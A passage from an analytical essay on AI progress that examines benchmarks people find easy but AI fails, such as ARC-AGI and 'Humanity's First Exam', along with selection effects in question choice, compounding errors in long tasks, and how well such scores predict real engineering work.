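METR's unpublished data may already support one of these rows, but outsiders will need at least another year of scores to tell which. They will also need new tests, because scores on a test stop rising once models get nearly everything right, which would look like a stall even if AI were still improving quickly.

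Progress at other companies would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI got its big improvement from reinforcement learning in 2024, and it also has good coding agents. If agents sped up Anthropic, OpenAI should speed up again. If OpenAI keeps its current pace, a late gain from reinforcement learning becomes a better explanation for Anthropic's speedup.

Epoch could also repeat its test with each new generation of models, using methods too recent to be in their training data. If AI began to match good human methods and report its results honestly, it would be doing the part of research that people still do. If its scores stayed around 15% while its coding kept improving, research would probably speed up only until people couldn't keep up with the experiments.

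Revenue is a useful check because it doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. But the combined growth rate can rise even if no company's does. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. Growth well above tenfold would be a clearer sign of acceleration.

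The companies have the most direct evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend that they track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and how they split their research budget between computers and people. If each improvement took more computing power than the last while researchers waited for results, progress would be close to stalling. If the companies were making faster progress with the same computing power and fewer people, AI would be doing more of the research. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these figures secret, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry.

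## What we learn from tests that people pass and AI fails

People who doubt that superintelligence is near often point to simple things that AI still gets wrong. Researchers test for such failures with human-easy benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that ordinary people can do but AI fails when the test is new. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

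### Puzzles nobody can memorize

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use small grids of coloured squares. In one puzzle, each example is a pair of grids. The first has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that every black area the green lines completely enclose is now yellow. After a few such pairs, the test-taker gets a new grid and has to draw its partner. Nobody explains the rule, but most people see it quickly.

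Two people who took the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two people without special training found the answer. Other people may have tried the same puzzle and failed, so meeting this standard doesn't mean a puzzle is easy for everyone.

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can build the skill in or produce it with enough practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. In simplified form, a system that masters a task scores

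*D* / (*P* + *E*),

where *D* is how much the task differs from anything the system has practised, *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with and *E* is the experience it needed. Its intelligence is the average over many tasks. Suppose two new engineers at the dental software company both learn to repair the calendar, but one needs a week of practice and the other needs a year. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this measure, even though they now do equally good work.

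ARC-AGI puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to count and recognize objects, so an AI that fails one is unlikely to be missing a fact. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the AI may have trouble working out a new rule from a few examples, or it may just have misread the grid.

An employer may not care how efficiently an AI learns unless examples are scarce. The dental company would use an agent that had needed a million examples to learn about calendars, as long as it fixed the company's calendar. But nobody can supply a million examples of the odd rules that the company's engineers wrote ten years ago, so an agent that learns quickly would be worth more for work that involves those rules.

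### How quickly AI caught up

In May 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was new, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by the end of that year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% by repeatedly revising its own answers. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

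Much cheaper systems caught up soon afterward. ARC Prize also holds a competition for entries that run offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). One entrant reports reaching 87% in twelve hours with a freely available model on four graphics chips (Frieder 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*).

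Frieder's system has agents write programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second. Programming ability helps here because the examples double as tests. A wrong output on any of them shows that the agent has the wrong rule. The puzzles look nothing like software engineering, but a computer can check much of the work in both, which is what makes coding easy to automate.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The AI receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. To score 100%, the AI must complete every level of every game in no more actions than a human baseline.

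| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | about 80% | not reported |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates, from records of the human tests, that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. In March, people commonly summarized the results as 100% for humans and under 1% for AI, but the 100% meant that people could solve every game, not that a typical person would get a perfect score. The gap between the average tester and AI was still very large, but about half what that summary suggested.

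The number of actions matters as much as the score, because actions count as experience in Chollet's formula. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it finished a game. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This doesn't make Astra a more efficient learner than people by Chollet's full measure, which also counts what a system already knows. Astra had already trained on far more text and code than anyone could read in a lifetime.

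### What an adapted setup changes

The adapted setup mainly gives the model a better memory. In July, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. An engineer would also struggle if she couldn't remember the reasons for her earlier actions.

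OpenAI changed two settings. One preserved the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarized older history, as Codex does in ordinary use, instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that using one setup for every model keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. It now publishes both scores, but still thinks a future AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. The standard score is better for comparing models that have to manage their own notes. The adapted score is more useful for predicting whether agents will replace programmers, since no company would deliberately take away an agent's memory.

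Better software around a model can raise its score even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write down each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this reached 99% on the public games in July, when the best standard score on the hidden games was 7.8%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the public games seem to be easier and the researchers reran games that went badly and kept the higher score. But they didn't retrain the models, so much of the earlier failure was due to the software around the models rather than a lack of ability.

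The test was still useful because the low scores led people to look for the cause. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of reasoning error. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine its own model's games, where it found the problem with memory.

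### Easy questions, asked again and again

ARC-AGI tests how AI handles unfamiliar tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can reliably answer simple questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

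The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group are close variations on one another, with different names or layouts, for example. Four people tried one question from each group without calculators or AI, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three of the four got it right. The typical question took a person about a minute.

The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. The weakest model scored 19%.

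If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models did much better because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Moravec's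 paradox predicts this pattern.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best AI. On the questions in the final version, a person working alone was right 91% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the top models. Nobody asked the same person the same kind of question 16 times. If people's mistakes were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time (calculated from the unrounded score). Their mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure may be higher, but it could easily be below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92%.

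### The effect of choosing questions that AI gets wrong

Tests that people find easy can make AI look worse than it is, because researchers choose the questions that AI gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 10,000 easy questions and errs at random on 3% of them. If a researcher publishes the 300 it missed as a test, the model's original answers score zero. But if the model took the test again, it would get about 291 of the 300 right, because its errors were random.

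If the model always gets 100 of the 300 wrong and missed the other 200 by chance, it would get about 196 right on a retest, or 65%. So the retest separates chance misses from lasting failures, and only the lasting failures show a gap in what the model can do.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question if any of five models got it wrong on any of four tries, so an easy question could get into the exam because of one wrong answer in 20 attempts. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have a 46% chance of being included (1 − 0.97^20).

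However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so bad luck during the selection didn't lower their scores. The exam still contains the kinds of question that earlier models found hard, so newer models probably score above 97% on ordinary easy questions.

The clearest sign of a real gap is a question that many models keep getting wrong. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, although they rarely failed the other three. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that eight models all failed 461 of its 2,876 items on each of three tries. Even if each try had a 50% chance of failing, all 24 tries on an item would fail by chance only about once in 17 million items.

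But models can also agree because the official answer is wrong. Choosing questions that AI misses makes this more likely, since models are likely to be marked wrong on faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues started their final check with 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, and threw out 115 for problems such as ambiguity or an incorrect answer. According to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors.

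Even a real gap may not last long. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on all 16 tries for about 50% of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was for 74%.

### Why rare mistakes matter in long tasks

No one pays an engineer to count steaming mugs, so it's fair to ask why a company should care about these scores. One reason is that long jobs consist of many small steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time:

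0.97^20 ≈ 0.54.

An average score of 97% hides this problem, while a test that requires repeated success makes it obvious.

The calculation holds only if the agent never notices a mistake. If it caught and fixed four-fifths of them, it would get each step right 99.4% of the time and all 20 steps right 89% of the time. Coding agents often catch mistakes when they run the program's tests. An agent could also do each step three times and use the majority answer. If its errors were random, this would cut the error rate from 3% to about 0.3% per step, and the agent would complete all 20 steps about 95% of the time.

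Repetition doesn't help with lasting errors, though. Suppose an agent at the dental company builds the settings page for text reminders, and a banner covers half of the Save button. The automatic tests pass because the button exists. The agent misses the problem every time it checks a screenshot, but the first receptionist to open the page sees it immediately. Hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures on Humanity's First Exam, counting each question a model got wrong as one failure.

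Another common mistake, found in about 8% of the wrong answers, was to answer a familiar version of the question and ignore a detail the researchers had changed, or to accept a false premise. This would matter even in work without pictures. An engineer might see it when a clinic asks for reminders on Friday for Monday appointments and the agent builds the usual version, which sends them the day before.

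The models took the exam without tools, so the results probably exaggerate how often an agent would make such mistakes. An agent that can run code could enlarge part of a screenshot or read the position of each button from the page itself. It would also help if agents said when they were unsure. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so a supervisor can't yet tell whether these warnings are worth following up.

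### Whether the scores predict real work

Only a few models have taken both these tests and tests of real work, and their results on the two don't match well. GPT-6.2 Astra was far more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's First Exam (92% to 74%), but Fable did much better on Epoch AI's real-work test (82% to 65%). GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points on the exam, but the two scored about the same on the Remote Labor Index.

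Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, and also on Epoch's test. Perhaps a model that keeps good notes during a game also works better on a real project. But with only two models to rank, the tests had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck.

The tests also give different measures of how fast AI is improving. Between March and September 2026, the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.5% to 62.7%. Over about the same period, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours only doubled. The ARC-AGI-3 score made agents look almost useless in March, when they were already doing a good deal of real work, and by September it made their progress look much more sudden than it was.

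Scores on the games probably make changes in AI ability look more sudden than they are. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A modest improvement in understanding can therefore raise a score from near zero to nearly full marks. An ordinary engineering task has more parts, and an agent that understands most of them may still need help with one.

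Real work also requires an agent to find out what somebody wants. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has "very low wisdom," and says it struggles to work out what the user is asking for. He reports that most feedback on the model has been negative. Annoyed people are more likely to post, so this is weak evidence of how often the model fails, but the complaint fits its middling result on Epoch's test. An AI playing ARC-AGI-3 also has to discover the goal, but that goal is fixed and the game indicates when the player has reached it, whereas customers may change their minds.

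ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of human-level general intelligence, partly because the games have definite goals and always respond to an action in the same way. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed that the result was impressive but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks." Epoch's test supported his prediction about a month later, when GPT-6 Astra failed to meet the standard for an employee on any task.

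### What these tests can show about programmers

An AI that fails a test people find easy may still be able to do most of a programmer's work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in July. By then, according to OpenAI, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Claude models were also doing badly on ARC-AGI-3 in May, when they were already writing most of Anthropic's code.

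If AI does 99% of the work but still can't detect that a banner covers the Save button, somebody has to look at the page. That person might not have to be an engineer, since a receptionist could notice the problem without any training. Tests of abilities that nearly everyone has may therefore be better evidence of whether software companies will need people than of whether they will need programmers.

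A perfect score removes one reason to think that AI can't do the job, but it doesn't show that AI can. Likewise, an applicant who solves every puzzle in a job interview may turn out to be a poor engineer because she never asks customers what they need.

Tests that people find easy are more informative about superintelligence, but they can only rule it out. If researchers can easily find many kinds of intellectual task that most people do well and the best AI keeps failing, AI isn't superintelligent yet. If they could no longer find any, AI might still only match ordinary people. Such tests already seem to be getting harder to make. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with original ideas, which many people also find hard.

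A company that wants to know where its own engineers are still needed could build a better test from their work. Whenever a reviewer at the dental company spots an obvious mistake by an agent, she could save the task. The company could then give the saved tasks to each new model several times to see which mistakes recur and which were bad luck. It would also need a random sample of all the agents' tasks, because it couldn't tell from failures alone how often agents make such mistakes in an ordinary week.
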